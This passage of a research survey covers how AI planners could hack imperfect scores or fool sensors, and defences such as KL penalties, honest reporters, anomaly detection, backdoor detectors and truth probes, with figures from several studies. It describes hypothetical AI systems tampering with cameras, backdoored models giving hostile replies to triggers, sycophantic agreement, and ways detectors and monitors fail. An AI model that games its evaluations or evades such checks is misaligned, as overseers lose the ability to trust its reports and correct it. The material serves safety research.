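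The sampler can't remove unsafe responses that the check lets through, and it can still favour them if they score well. Wachi and colleagues recommend combining the sampler with a better filter and with reward models that give their highest scores to safe responses.

### Penalties on KL divergence

A more common restraint in training language models is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. Training then maximises the average score minus β times the divergence. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(score/β), so a small β lets high-scoring responses dominate. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved from the original, but did not give better responses at a given divergence.

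KL divergence is the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability has changed, averaged over the new model's responses. Logarithms grow slowly, so a large change to a rare response's probability adds little to the divergence. Making a response 10,000 times as likely, by raising its probability from one in a million to 1%, gives a divergence of about 0.08, using natural logarithms. Always picking the better of two random responses, the mildest form of best-of-N, gives a larger divergence of about 0.19. The order is reversed for the coverage coefficient, which is about 101 for the rare response and at most 2 for the better of two.

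Because of this weakness, the penalty can fail when errors have heavy tails, as Kwa and colleagues proved. Suppose the score is quality plus an error, and the chance of an error above t is 1/t². Someone can then replace a small share of the model's responses with ones that have errors above t and leave the rest unchanged. The table shows the result for three values of t.

| Errors above | Share of responses moved | Gain in average score, at least about | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient |
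|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.13 | about 10,000 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.020 | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.003 | about 100 million |

From one row to the next, the score rises and the divergence falls. In the last row, 9,999 responses in 10,000 are as useful as before, so the gain in score reflects almost no change in quality. No fixed penalty on KL divergence can prevent this, because the gain eventually exceeds any multiple of the divergence. A penalty on the coverage coefficient discourages these changes far more strongly, but it may also fail if errors have even heavier tails. This is one reason to limit the range of scores, as Wachi and colleagues do.

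The failure mainly concerns usefulness. If the extreme responses are harmless nonsense, a model that gives them one time in 10,000 is hardly dangerous. A KL limit bounds the risk, but loosely. Suppose one response in a million is unsafe. A divergence of 0.19 then allows a risk of up to about 2%. Choosing the better of two random responses has the same divergence, but its risk is at most two in a million.

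Kwa and colleagues also show that loosening the penalty makes the trained model more useful if the errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Since the reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, the KL penalty may work well enough for many current systems. Its weakness matters most when a few responses have extremely large errors, and developers would rarely see such responses in ordinary tests.

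### Some pressure can be better than none

Marklund and colleagues' Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, answers whether a designer should use an imperfect score at all if hard search is dangerous. They start from the policies that would do best if chosen with no information about the designer's preferences or the environment. The agent picks from these at random, but a score shifts the probabilities, and a KL penalty limits the shift. A number λ measures how strongly the score counts.

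According to the theorem, some score and some λ above zero give a higher average true reward than ignoring the score, however few bits about the designer's preferences the score is allowed to contain. The theorem requires only that some starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose half of the starting policies do nothing useful (true reward 0, score 0), almost half do the job (true reward 1, score 1), and one in 1,000 causes a disaster but appears to be a great success (true reward −1, score 10).

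| Pressure (λ) | Average true reward | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.55 | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 10% |
| 1 | −0.87 | 92% |

A little pressure makes the agent more useful on average, but more pressure destroys that usefulness. Even the setting with the best average in the table is 17 times as likely to cause a disaster as a random choice. The average improves only because a disaster loses no more reward than a success gains. If a disaster had a true reward of −100, even the slightest pressure would lower the average. This does not contradict the theorem, which guarantees that a suitable score exists, but not that the designer's own score is suitable.

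The theorem also doesn't determine which λ to use, how much the agent would gain, or how far λ could rise before the result became catastrophic. A designer would have to find these by experiment, which could be dangerous, because in the example λ = 0.3 helps and λ = 0.5 already does harm. Marklund and colleagues accept that restraining a system in this way limits its value, and consider it an open problem to reduce the risk without losing capability.

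### An agent that doesn't want a high score

These methods start with a planner that seeks a high score and then limit how hard it searches. Turner and Baker argue that designers should not build such a planner. They compare two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One child cares only about choosing plans that his mother would rate highly, and the other cares about working hard.

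At first the two children behave alike. As the first child becomes cleverer, he notices that his mother likes the gym teacher and unconsciously rates plans higher if they bring him near the teacher. Eventually he looks for any argument or strange sequence of scribbles that would make her give an absurdly high rating. The second child has no reason to look for these, because they don't get any work done.

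Turner and Baker call the first pattern *grader optimization*. Such an agent treats a high evaluation as its main or only goal, so it can exploit any error in the evaluation. For the same reason, they object to choosing the highest-rated plan out of all possible plans. An agent with good values would still evaluate plans, but only a few sensible ones. Turner says he usually considers at most three.

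Considering so few plans limits the risk. If a random plan has a one-in-a-million chance of fooling the agent's judgement, the best of three has at most a three-in-a-million chance. A commenter added that a sensible agent would also consider what would happen if it used a given method to generate plans. It would foresee that searching all possible plans for the one it rated highest would turn up one that fooled its judgement, so it would reject that method.

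Much of the discussion was about whether such an agent could keep up with one that searches harder. One commenter expected it to lose to an otherwise equal system that came closer to choosing the highest-rated plan. Turner thought the reverse, because a system that searches everything must spend effort defending its judgement against plans its own search finds, and would do better not to consider most of them. Neither side had measurements, and the answer probably varies by task. A full search is wasteful when most high-rated plans exploit errors in the rating, but hard to beat when the rating is reliable, as in chess.

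The same commenter doubted that a narrower search is safe enough, because people consider few plans and still fall for scams and join cults. Turner replied that these cases usually involve someone else trying to deceive them. The commenter answered that many dangerous ideologies come from people sincerely trying to answer hard questions, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner agreed that people sometimes deceive themselves in this way and said the argument had made him think dangerous ideas are more common than he had believed.

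Others thought that people already choose plans by how highly they rate them. Another commenter compared human planning to an image generator steered by a classifier, with the brain proposing plausible plans and nudging them towards ones that seem likely to succeed. If the brain looked only for the highest-rated plan, plausible or not, it would arrive at nonsense. For example, the commenter expected GPT-3 to write a reasonable essay in praise of a company when asked, but thought that a search for the highest-scoring text could produce the word "good" repeated 600 times. On this view, a planner is safer if it draws its ideas from a good model of sensible plans, as a quantilizer does.

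Making the choice between options probabilistic doesn't always help. One commenter argued that a realistic planner would choose options with probabilities that rise with their estimated value, instead of always taking the highest, because the highest estimate is often just noise. Another replied that the two rules are nearly identical when the difference in estimated value is large enough. For example, a rule that weights options by e^(score/β), with β set to 1, favors an option that scores 20 points more than another by almost 500 million to one.

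It's also unclear how to give an agent good values. Turner did not claim to know how to do it perfectly, but inferred that it must be possible because some people do care about working hard. He also did not claim to offer the benefits of search without the risks, since an agent with bad values would still be dangerous. An agent tries to avoid plans that look like tricks by its own standards, so if its values differ slightly from its programmers', it may see a plan they would call an exploit as a clever solution.

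Christiano mainly replied that planning may be too useful to give up. Developers could avoid building systems that search for high-scoring plans if planning didn't help much, or if they could persuade everyone else not to build them. But an agent trained by other means might learn to plan internally, and nobody would have chosen its search method or limited its search. Writing for the Alignment Research Center, he extends this argument to research on how training shapes an AI's values and habits. He says that if planning with a sophisticated predictor is an effective way to make decisions, developers will either build systems that do it openly or train systems that need to do it internally.

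Turner and Baker's objection is strong against a planner that searches all plans for the one with the highest rating, but it doesn't remove the need for a good predictor. An agent that cares about the diamond itself, and not about what the cameras show, still has to rely on its predictor to know which plans keep the diamond safe. If the predictor represents a diamond that has been stolen and replaced with a convincing replica in the same way as a protected diamond, the agent can choose the theft believing the diamond is safe, even if it considers only three plans.

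## Finding out what the predictor knows

A predictor may distinguish theft from protection internally even when it forecasts the same footage for both. Suppose a plan involves hanging a painted screen in front of the vault's camera, and the screen tears an hour later. To forecast the tear, the predictor has to keep track of the screen. Its calculations would then contain information about the tampering, and if people could read this information, they could reject the plan. Saying that a predictor *knows* about tampering means only that its calculations contain and use this information.

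Christiano and colleagues prefer this approach to adding cameras or limiting the search. The planner could search as hard as before but would gain nothing by fooling the sensors, because people would learn of the tampering anyway. The approach requires the predictor to represent the difference between tampered and accurate sensor readings in a usable form. The Alignment Research Center treats the question of whether a predictor must do this as a separate problem.

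### Two reporters

Christiano and colleagues describe the predictor as working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into predicted footage. They connect a second output, called the *reporter*, to the first stage. The reporter answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" from the predictor's internal state.

Developers can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. For example, they could let a weak AI system run the vault, so that people can follow everything it does and label the answers with confidence. Developers hope the reporter will also correctly answer questions about plans that nobody can follow.

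Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. The *direct translator* finds where the predictor's internal state represents the diamond and translates that representation into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the footage to predict what a person would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
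| The diamond stays and the camera shows it | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows an empty vault | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and covers the camera clumsily | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it and leaves a perfect replica | Stolen | Safe |

The training data cannot include correctly labelled examples of the last row, because the labellers would be fooled too. The two reporters therefore get the same score. Labelling mistakes favour the human simulator. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training examples, the human simulator reproduces all ten mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator's correct answers to those ten are marked wrong.

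To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues imagine that both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The person's net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator would look through the points, find the diamond and choose the matching value. Christiano and colleagues accept that real networks are messier, but they think any solution would have to handle this simple case too.

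### Attempts to favour the honest reporter

Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can find one plausible situation in which it would produce the wrong reporter.

One strategy is to get better labels by having a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool a second person who is watching. The operator then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one.

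But a reporter could imitate a more thorough person who checks all 100 weaknesses. It would match every label the operator can supply, yet still miss an attack that relies on something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

Developers could use AI assistants to teach the operator more before the labelling begins. Christiano and colleagues reply that acquiring knowledge by training a network may cost much less than any process that also explains the knowledge to people. For example, a network that predicts how a protein folds may cost far less to train than one that can also explain why. The operator could then still lack knowledge that the predictor has, unless developers spent much more on the assistants than on the predictor.

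A second strategy is to penalise reporters that do a lot of computing, because the human simulator has to rerun a person's reasoning for each question, while the direct translator only looks up a result that the predictor has already calculated. This can fail when the predictor is large, because translating may take more computation as the predictor grows, while imitating a person doesn't. Suppose that imitating a person takes 10 billion steps and that the predictor tracks 10 trillion variables. A translator that has to read even 1% of them needs 100 billion steps, so the penalty favours the human simulator. A penalty on the reporter's complexity can fail in the same way, since a larger predictor may need a more complex translator.

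Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about the penalty on computing than about most of their other ideas. Some inferences a person would need to make are extremely hard to compute, and the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work on them. A well-chosen training set might contain enough of these inferences for honest answers to require less computation, but they leave this question open.

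The third strategy is to favour reporters that use only the early parts of the predictor's calculation. If the predictor computes events in order, the direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The human simulator must wait until the predictor has computed what the footage will show, such as whether the screen will tear.

The counterexample is a robber who first tampers with the cameras so well that nobody could notice, and only then decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the tampering is complete, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be stolen is still undecided. A reporter that answers as soon as it can establish either what people will believe or whether the diamond is safe would finish sooner than the direct translator, so the penalty would favour it. That reporter would say the diamond is safe even if the robber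 went on to steal it.

These counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but not that it usually would. For small test problems, such as the grid world with two cameras and a pressure plate, the Alignment Research Center sees very little reason to expect the human simulator to be easier to learn, and thinks that simply training a classifier should work. The worry is about predictors that model the world very differently from a person. Under strong search, even a reporter that is nearly always honest may not be enough.

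### Looking for the usual reason

*Mechanistic anomaly detection*, which the Alignment Research Center proposed in 2022, avoids asking the predictor questions in human language. The procedure has four steps.

1. Collect cases in which the predictor forecasts a visible diamond and people are sure that nobody tampered with anything.
2. Find the reason why the predictor makes this forecast in those cases.
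3. When the planner proposes a new plan that also leads to a visible diamond, work out how far the same reason accounts for the new forecast.
4. If it doesn't account for it, flag the plan.

For instance, suppose the predictor simulates physics in detail. The diamond normally looks the same from one frame to the next because the camera picks up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that hardly changes. If a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames, the arrangement of atoms changes, and the picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance.

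Even an atom-for-atom replica of the diamond should raise the alarm. Atoms in a diamond usually stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them. The robbery was an enormous disturbance, which someone arranged so that everything would look the same afterward. The Alignment Research Center suggests that we could define the diamond as not stolen if it really does keep appearing for the normal reason.

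This method examines how the predictor arrives at its forecast, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It should pass a strange plan that keeps the diamond in place, but not a routine-looking plan that ends with a replica.

### What would count as a reason

An explanation of why the predictor forecasts a diamond has to come from the predictor's own weights and the kinds of input it receives. It also has to account for the very specific pattern of millions of pixels forming a picture of a diamond that is consistent across several camera angles and over time. Saying that we trained the predictor to match reality is true but useless, because it applies equally well to accurate forecasts of tampered footage.

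A proof would meet these demands, but nobody expects to prove such things about a large network, so the Alignment Research Center wants a weaker kind of explanation that later evidence could overturn. It must also be possible to split the explanation into parts and measure how much each contributes to a single forecast. Suppose the predictor's estimate that the diamond will appear safe averages 0.2 over the trusted cases, and a new plan raises it to 0.9. If the normal explanation accounts for 0.65 of the 0.7 increase, the plan looks ordinary. If it accounts for only 0.05, something else is producing the diamond on the screen.

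The Alignment Research Center gives a cleaner example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Patterns called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. In the trusted cases, one sensor detects a cell that is on and a second sensor detects another exactly 200 steps later, always because the same glider passed both. A new case may give identical readings because two separate gliders happened to arrive at the right times. A good notion of a reason would distinguish this case from the trusted ones even if nobody had told the system what a glider is.

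The reason also has to be general enough to cover new honest plans, but not so general that it covers tampering. If it mentions the particular locks in the trusted cases, the detector will flag every plan that uses a new lock. If it is as broad as "the system's actions kept a diamond on the screen", the detector will miss tampering. False alarms also limit how much the detector improves safety. Suppose it flags 95% of tampering plans, but also 90% of honest plans because they are unfamiliar. It lets through 5% of the tampering plans and 10% of the honest ones, so it only halves the odds that an apparently safe plan is unsafe.

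In 2022 the Alignment Research Center said it did not yet have an adequate definition of an explanation, and it saw a good chance that finding explanations for large networks would be impossible. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* gives its current aim as predicting properties of a network's outputs at least as accurately as sampling them would. That would be progress towards explaining networks, but it would still fall short of distinguishing a diamond from a replica.

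### Tests with tampered measurements

Meanwhile, experimenters have replaced reasons with rougher substitutes, mostly statistics of a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research produced an early set of tests, building the vault programs and three other data sets.

Each data set has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the truth, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The vault programs come from 29 easy templates, which never lead to successful tampering, and 76 hard ones. The trusted programs use only the easy templates. The researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements, including tampered ones, and then tried to turn it into a detector without using the true labels from the untrusted part.

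Two of the other data sets are closer to real tasks. One consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI system that must earn a certain profit. Some of the fictional systems earn the money, while others build a fake bank website. The measurements are GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and reading the transaction records. The second consists of short programs with tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers returns twice the first one, and passes because the tests only add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The remaining data set is an artificial text-editing task.

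The researchers evaluated each detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen real success a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

The simplest method is to train on the trusted cases and hope that the detector generalises, as in the original plan for the reporter. Roger and colleagues also tried *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained one probe to recognise cases where some measurements are positive and others negative, which probably involve something like failed tampering, and then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. They trained another to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, in the hope that fake successes would look less like the trusted ones than real successes would. For a third method, they removed from the activations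 the information about whether all the measurements were positive, then trained a probe on the trusted cases.

| Data set | Result |
|---|---|
| Vault programs | Four methods beat the simple ones |
| Stories | All three probes beat the simple methods |
| Text editing | The first two probes beat the simple methods |
| Short programs | The simple methods did better than the probes |

No method matched a probe trained on the true labels, so the models held information that the methods failed to extract. On the stories, some probes trained on trusted cases did worse than guessing because they tended to score the fake successes higher than the real ones. This is a small example of the failure that Christiano and colleagues feared, in which what a probe learns from easy cases misleads it on hard ones.

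The researchers made the tampering examples themselves or had GPT-4 generate them, and did not train any system to tamper. This matters most for the probe that learns from failed tampering. A planner that selects only plans with perfect predicted readings would discard the failures, leaving the probe little to learn from unless developers kept the discarded plans.

The mix of cases also affected which method worked best. On the vault programs, the first two probes stayed accurate at every proportion of fakes tested, but the third beat them when fakes were common relative to real successes. So developers who don't know the unsafe share may not know which detector to use.

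### Quirky models

*Quirky* language models answer correctly in one context and follow a faulty rule in another. Alex Mallen and colleagues introduced them in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). The model should answer an addition problem correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and make Bob's characteristic mistake if it mentions Bob. A detector has to identify when the model is using Bob's rule.

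Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), of the research group EleutherAI, found in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that a detector could succeed under this design just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. They replaced the two names with 16 for each character and used different names in training and testing. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with only Alice-like names, and tested them on the hardest quarter. Detection got worse or stayed the same on nearly every task they compared.

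They trained two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many detectors on each. Most detectors measured how far the model's activations on a new question were from its activations on trusted questions. The table shows the detectors' average AUROC on four of the ten tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
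| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On arithmetic, the averages for Llama ranged from 0.89 to 0.97. On the other five tasks they ranged from 0.42 to 0.53, no better than guessing. On three of those five, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two characters, so there was nothing to detect. It had learned to do so on the other two, which are shown in the table, but the detectors still failed. The population task had a further problem because the correct answers for Alice were all "true" among the easy questions and all "false" among the hard ones.

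Using several detectors together may help less than expected. Detectors that read activations in different ways gave almost the same results, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 across tasks and layers. Another type, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer, agreed with them less, but simply combining the two types did not improve detection. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may suit low-stakes uses but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and tests. They took their questions from a fixed set and did not use a search to select among them.

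### Comparing a case with trusted examples

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) got much better results by measuring the effects of weight changes instead of using activations. They change a model's weights slightly, many times, and record how each change affects its performance on a set of trusted examples and its tendency to give the answer it originally gave in the new case. If the two rise and fall together, the model is probably handling the new case the same way as the trusted ones. If they vary independently, the method flags the case.

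The reasoning is that a hidden mechanism must not affect normal behaviour, or ordinary tests would reveal it. It should therefore depend largely on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour. Changing those weights disturbs the hidden mechanism but not the trusted examples, so the two records don't match.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on *backdoors*, faults that someone plants in a model so that a particular trigger changes its behaviour. They trained language models to give a hostile reply to the trigger, which was a fixed marker in the prompt in the simple version and a short biography in the harder one. From the biography, the model could infer that the user was a software engineer.

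| Model and trigger | Best AUROC using activations | AUROC of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, fixed marker | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, fixed marker | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2B, user's occupation | 0.76 | 0.98 |

The rows with a fixed marker show the results after the longest training. The new method takes more compute to run than methods based on activations, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a detector that needs less compute first and using the new method to confirm its alarms. The new method also needs examples in which people trust how the model reached its answer, not just the answer. Such examples may be hard to get for a planner whose plans nobody understands.

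A planted backdoor may be easier to isolate than sensor tampering. Someone added it to a model that worked without it, so it can occupy weights that normal behaviour doesn't need. But a predictor may use the same knowledge of light, cameras and glass to forecast footage of a replica as it does for a real diamond. The argument about separate weights would then be weaker, and the language-model tests don't show how much accuracy the predictor would lose.

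Most of these tests used fixed examples with planted triggers. One preliminary test by Keenan and colleagues also included images that a search algorithm had altered step by step until a classifier mislabelled them. On a map of how similarly the classifier handled the images, the altered ones formed groups separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but the algorithm searched for errors in the classifier without using the detector. A planner whose plans must also pass the detector would put pressure on both the classifier and the detector.

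### What these scores would mean for a planner

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many unsafe plans. Suppose half of the apparently successful plans tamper with the sensors, and developers set a detector to flag 1% of honest plans. Suppose also that the detector's suspicion scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for both kinds of plan. The table shows what these assumptions would imply for four of the AUROCs reported by Johnston and colleagues and by Keenan and colleagues.

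| AUROC | Where it came from | Tampering plans flagged | Unsafe share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | Quirky Llama, best average | 9% | 48% |
| 0.85 | Quirky Mistral, best average | 19% | 45% |
| 0.98 | Backdoor, user's occupation | 72% | 22% |
| 0.999 | Backdoor, fixed marker, early in training | 98% | 2% |

The detectors in the first two rows are the best of those that learned only from trusted examples, but they would hardly help at this setting. Accepting more false alarms on honest plans would catch more tampering, but the planner would lose more of its useful options. Even with the third detector, which seems nearly perfect, about 93% of the remaining plans would be unsafe if 49 in 50 apparently successful plans were unsafe to begin with.

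These figures are also based on the assumptions that the planner's plans resemble the test cases and that the planner does not rank the plans that pass. A detector can stop being useful if developers use it as a training target.

### Probes for truth

A truth probe looks for signs that the model represents a particular statement as true or false, rather than for anything unusual. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies as evidence that models often hold such information before they express it. In one of those studies, a probe could detect from a model's activations whether a claim was true, even when the text was misleading.

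Collin Burns and colleagues (2022) developed contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It takes a statement and its opposite, such as "the diamond is in the vault" and "the diamond is not in the vault", and looks for a pattern in the activations that gives the two statements probabilities that add up to one. It also requires the probabilities to be decisive, since otherwise it could assign one half to every statement.

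Both the truth and what a person would believe meet these conditions. Someone fooled by a replica might give the first statement a probability of 99% and the second 1%, which is consistent. As with the two reporters, if the model represents both the facts and people's beliefs about them, we can't tell from consistency alone which one the probe has found.

Johnston and colleagues also trained a probe on labelled examples to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, then used it to detect when a quirky model was following Bob's rule. Its AUROC on Mistral averaged 0.64, and on addition it was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A similar probe had worked much better in earlier research on models trained to misbehave when they saw a trigger. A probe trained on one kind of falsehood may therefore fail to detect other kinds.

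*MechELK* (2026) proposes a framework that combines several ways of reading a model's activations and then tries to verify what it finds. Its evaluation uses fixed sets of questions, including 817 from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to elicit popular falsehoods, and 1,200 for quirky models. People already know the answers to these questions, so the results can be scored, but a good result would not establish that the method works on facts people cannot check.

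### Training a model to answer honestly

Harris and colleagues propose telling a model in each training example how reliable its judge is, so that the model learns how its reward depends on that description. After training, the developers describe an ideal judge, hoping the model will answer as it would if nobody could fool its judge.

The researchers tested this on one-digit addition. The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, is given a sum and a user's answer and must say whether the answer is correct. When the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and a reward of s for agreeing, where s represents how easily flattery sways the judge. In training, the researchers varied s between 0.5 and 1.5 and included its value in the prompt. For the test, they set the value in the prompt to zero, a value that never appeared in training.

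The model agreed with 47.9% of the wrong answers when trained without descriptions, about the same as before training. When trained with descriptions, it agreed with 21.6%, and its overall accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. The improvement disappeared in a control where the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that they no longer matched the rewards.

The rate of false agreement varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The model learned to respond strongly to the description in six of the nine runs and kept flattering the user in the other three. Harris and colleagues present the experiment as a small proof of concept.

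It is also easier than the vault problem because the training includes judges who reward honesty, so the model has to extend a pattern it has already seen. Whenever s is below 1, the model gets more reward for correcting the user than for agreeing. If s is spread evenly over its range, correcting and agreeing get the same reward on average, which helps explain why training without the descriptions achieved nothing.

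In the vault, no judge available in training can recognise the best tampering. The model might learn to answer as the most careful person would, and then take a description of an ideal judge to mean a slightly more careful person. To test for this, researchers would need facts that the model knows and none of the training judges can detect, but that the researchers can check afterwards. The experiment's single-digit sums don't provide such facts. The sums also weren't chosen by a planner, so the experiment doesn't measure how honest the answers would remain if a search favoured the plans the model was most likely to be wrong about.

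## Whether safe and unsafe can always be told apart

Honest reporters, truth probes and anomaly detectors work only if the predictor's calculations for a protected diamond differ in some usable way from those for a convincing replica. Christiano, writing for the Alignment Research Center, asks whether such a difference must always exist.

Let f be a computation that outputs 1 if a plan's predicted result looks good. Suppose two clearly different mechanisms can make f(x) equal 1. The plan x may keep the diamond in place, or it may put a fake in front of the camera. Must there be an efficient procedure that identifies the mechanism for any such plan?

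The question would be much easier if the discriminator didn't have to be efficient, just as it would be easy to tell whether any number is prime if there were always time to try every possible divisor. But a discriminator that takes vastly more compute to run than the predictor is of little use to developers who have to check every plan.

The organisation's preferred approach requires that safe and unsafe actions can always be told apart, and that tampering always involves a different mechanism from honest success. The argument for the second claim is that ordinary sensor readings agree because they reflect the same objects, whereas tampered readings agree because someone designed them to.

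### Hope, doubts and an estimate

Christiano was hopeful mainly because he knew of no clear counterexample, which would be a function with two distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to tell them apart. It also seems odd that hidden structure could change the result of a calculation without leaving a detectable trace.

But some calculations do show that a structure exists without finding it. Suppose a manager wants to give each of 50 workers a different job, and each worker can do only some of the jobs. The manager makes a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, and enters a random number where the worker can do the job and zero where they can't. The table's determinant, a number that a computer can calculate quickly, is zero if no complete assignment exists and almost certainly not zero if one does. Other fast methods do find an assignment, just as better tests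 distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers, so this isn't a counterexample.

Christiano gives two reasons for doubting the conjecture. The first is that it covers every possible circuit (a network of simple operations that can represent any computation of a fixed size). It would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he had never seen a claim quite like it. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely. Without a precise definition, other researchers can't easily look for a counterexample, and supporters could adjust the definition to exclude any that turned up.

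His second doubt is that training might find the predictor but not the discriminator, even if an efficient discriminator exists.

Overall, he guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. This doesn't imply an 80% chance that tampering is undetectable. The conjecture might fail only for contrived circuits unlike any real predictor. It could also be true but insufficient, since an honest plan of a new kind may also involve a new mechanism.

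### Learning a test without the better one

Training rewards a predictor only for accurate forecasts, so there is no extra reward for determining whether the diamond in the footage is real. Developers would therefore have to find the discriminator separately, and it may be harder to learn than the predictor, just as the stronger primality tests may be harder to learn than the Fermat test.

Christiano would be more optimistic if one could describe the better test as a small change to the first, using fewer new parameters than the first test contains. The description might simply specify which parts of the first test should be random.

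A learner could find a better test much faster by modifying one it already has. In a hypothetical example, a learner tries programs in order of length and finds a 40-bit test after about a trillion attempts. If the better test takes 60 bits to write from scratch, finding it would take about a million times as long. But if the change to the first test can be described in 20 bits, finding the better one would take only about a million more attempts.

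Christiano thinks that such a description might exist for one of the stronger primality tests, but he did not have one. Even a short description would not settle the matter, because neural networks learn by gradual adjustment and may learn one test more easily than another of similar length.

### What a negative answer would mean

If no learnable procedure can recognise tampering, even a perfect reward for honest answers could not teach a model to give them, because the model would have no way to compute them.

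Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, has the same problem. It can help when an efficient discriminator exists but developers don't know how to train a model to use it. If none exists, even someone who completely understood the predictor's calculations could not tell from them whether a particular forecast depends on tampering, just as someone can follow every multiplication in the Fermat test without learning whether the number that passed is prime.

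Two other proposals use AI systems to help people judge difficult questions. In *debate*, AI systems argue against each other and a person decides who is right. In *amplification*, a person works through a hard question with AI assistants that handle parts of it. Christiano expects developers applying these methods to a predictor to search for models of the world that a person with such help can understand. But the most accurate model may be an opaque network. Developers could then use the understandable model and accept worse plans, or use the opaque one and face the original problem again.

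Accepting worse plans at least avoids the tampering. But developers who accept them may be unable to compete if others use the opaque predictors, and Christiano warns that a large enough disadvantage could be catastrophic unless developers coordinate.

Christiano is more hopeful about *recursive reward modelling*, in which AI assistants help people evaluate the work of more capable systems. It could succeed if people and their assistants hardened the sensors enough to withstand an attacker who plans with an opaque predictor that the defenders can't use. He finds this very plausible but says it probably depends on further assumptions about the world, which someone would need to test.

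He concludes that any method meant to work for arbitrarily capable systems would need to use some other property of tampering, or some fact about how the best decision-making works. But even if the conjecture is false, he thinks developers might manage the problem for a long time, perhaps until systems are well beyond human ability.

### Tampering that requires trying

Christiano suggests two fallbacks besides making tampering with the sensors harder than doing the task. One is to make the sensors hard enough to fool that it never happens by accident, and then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes plans. For example, a planner that places a picture exactly in front of a camera may have to calculate the camera's angle and field of view. Those calculations could reveal the tampering even if the predictor's own calculations do not.

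The weakness is that a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing the mechanisms, just as a predictor might forecast success without distinguishing them. Natural selection has produced moths whose wings look like bark, though no moth calculates what a bird will see. A proposer trained on many apparent successes could similarly pick up habits that fool cameras.

Christiano considers this the main obstacle but does not think it proves that the approach fails. He found no easy way to turn the primality example into one about proposers, so recognising a deliberate attempt may be a different problem from recognising tampering in a forecast.

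If the planner leaves the tampering to an agent it builds, and that agent has to tamper deliberately, the agent's own calculations should contain the evidence. Christiano therefore thinks a method that works for plans without such agents could plausibly extend to plans that create them.

### Relying on what the AI knows

The other fallback starts from the idea that it would be strange for an AI system to take over a building or a country without understanding what it was doing. Developers would define "knowledge" so that any system they worried about would count as knowing that it was tampering. They would then build a detector that catches tampering when the system knows it is tampering, and verify that the system understands its situation well enough for the detector to apply. They might check this understanding by monitoring how hard it is for the system to answer factual questions about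 its surroundings, and treat it as a warning if this became hard.

Nobody has a suitable definition of knowledge, and Christiano calls the idea a vague catch-all. He also warns against using the word to excuse failures. If a planner disempowers humanity using a predictor that can't distinguish real people from faked footage, the outcome is just as bad, even if one could say that the predictor "doesn't know" the difference and so hasn't been dishonest.

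Developers would also struggle to verify the system's understanding, because they can check answers only about plans that people can follow. They face the same limit when they train a reporter.

### A game between attacker and defender

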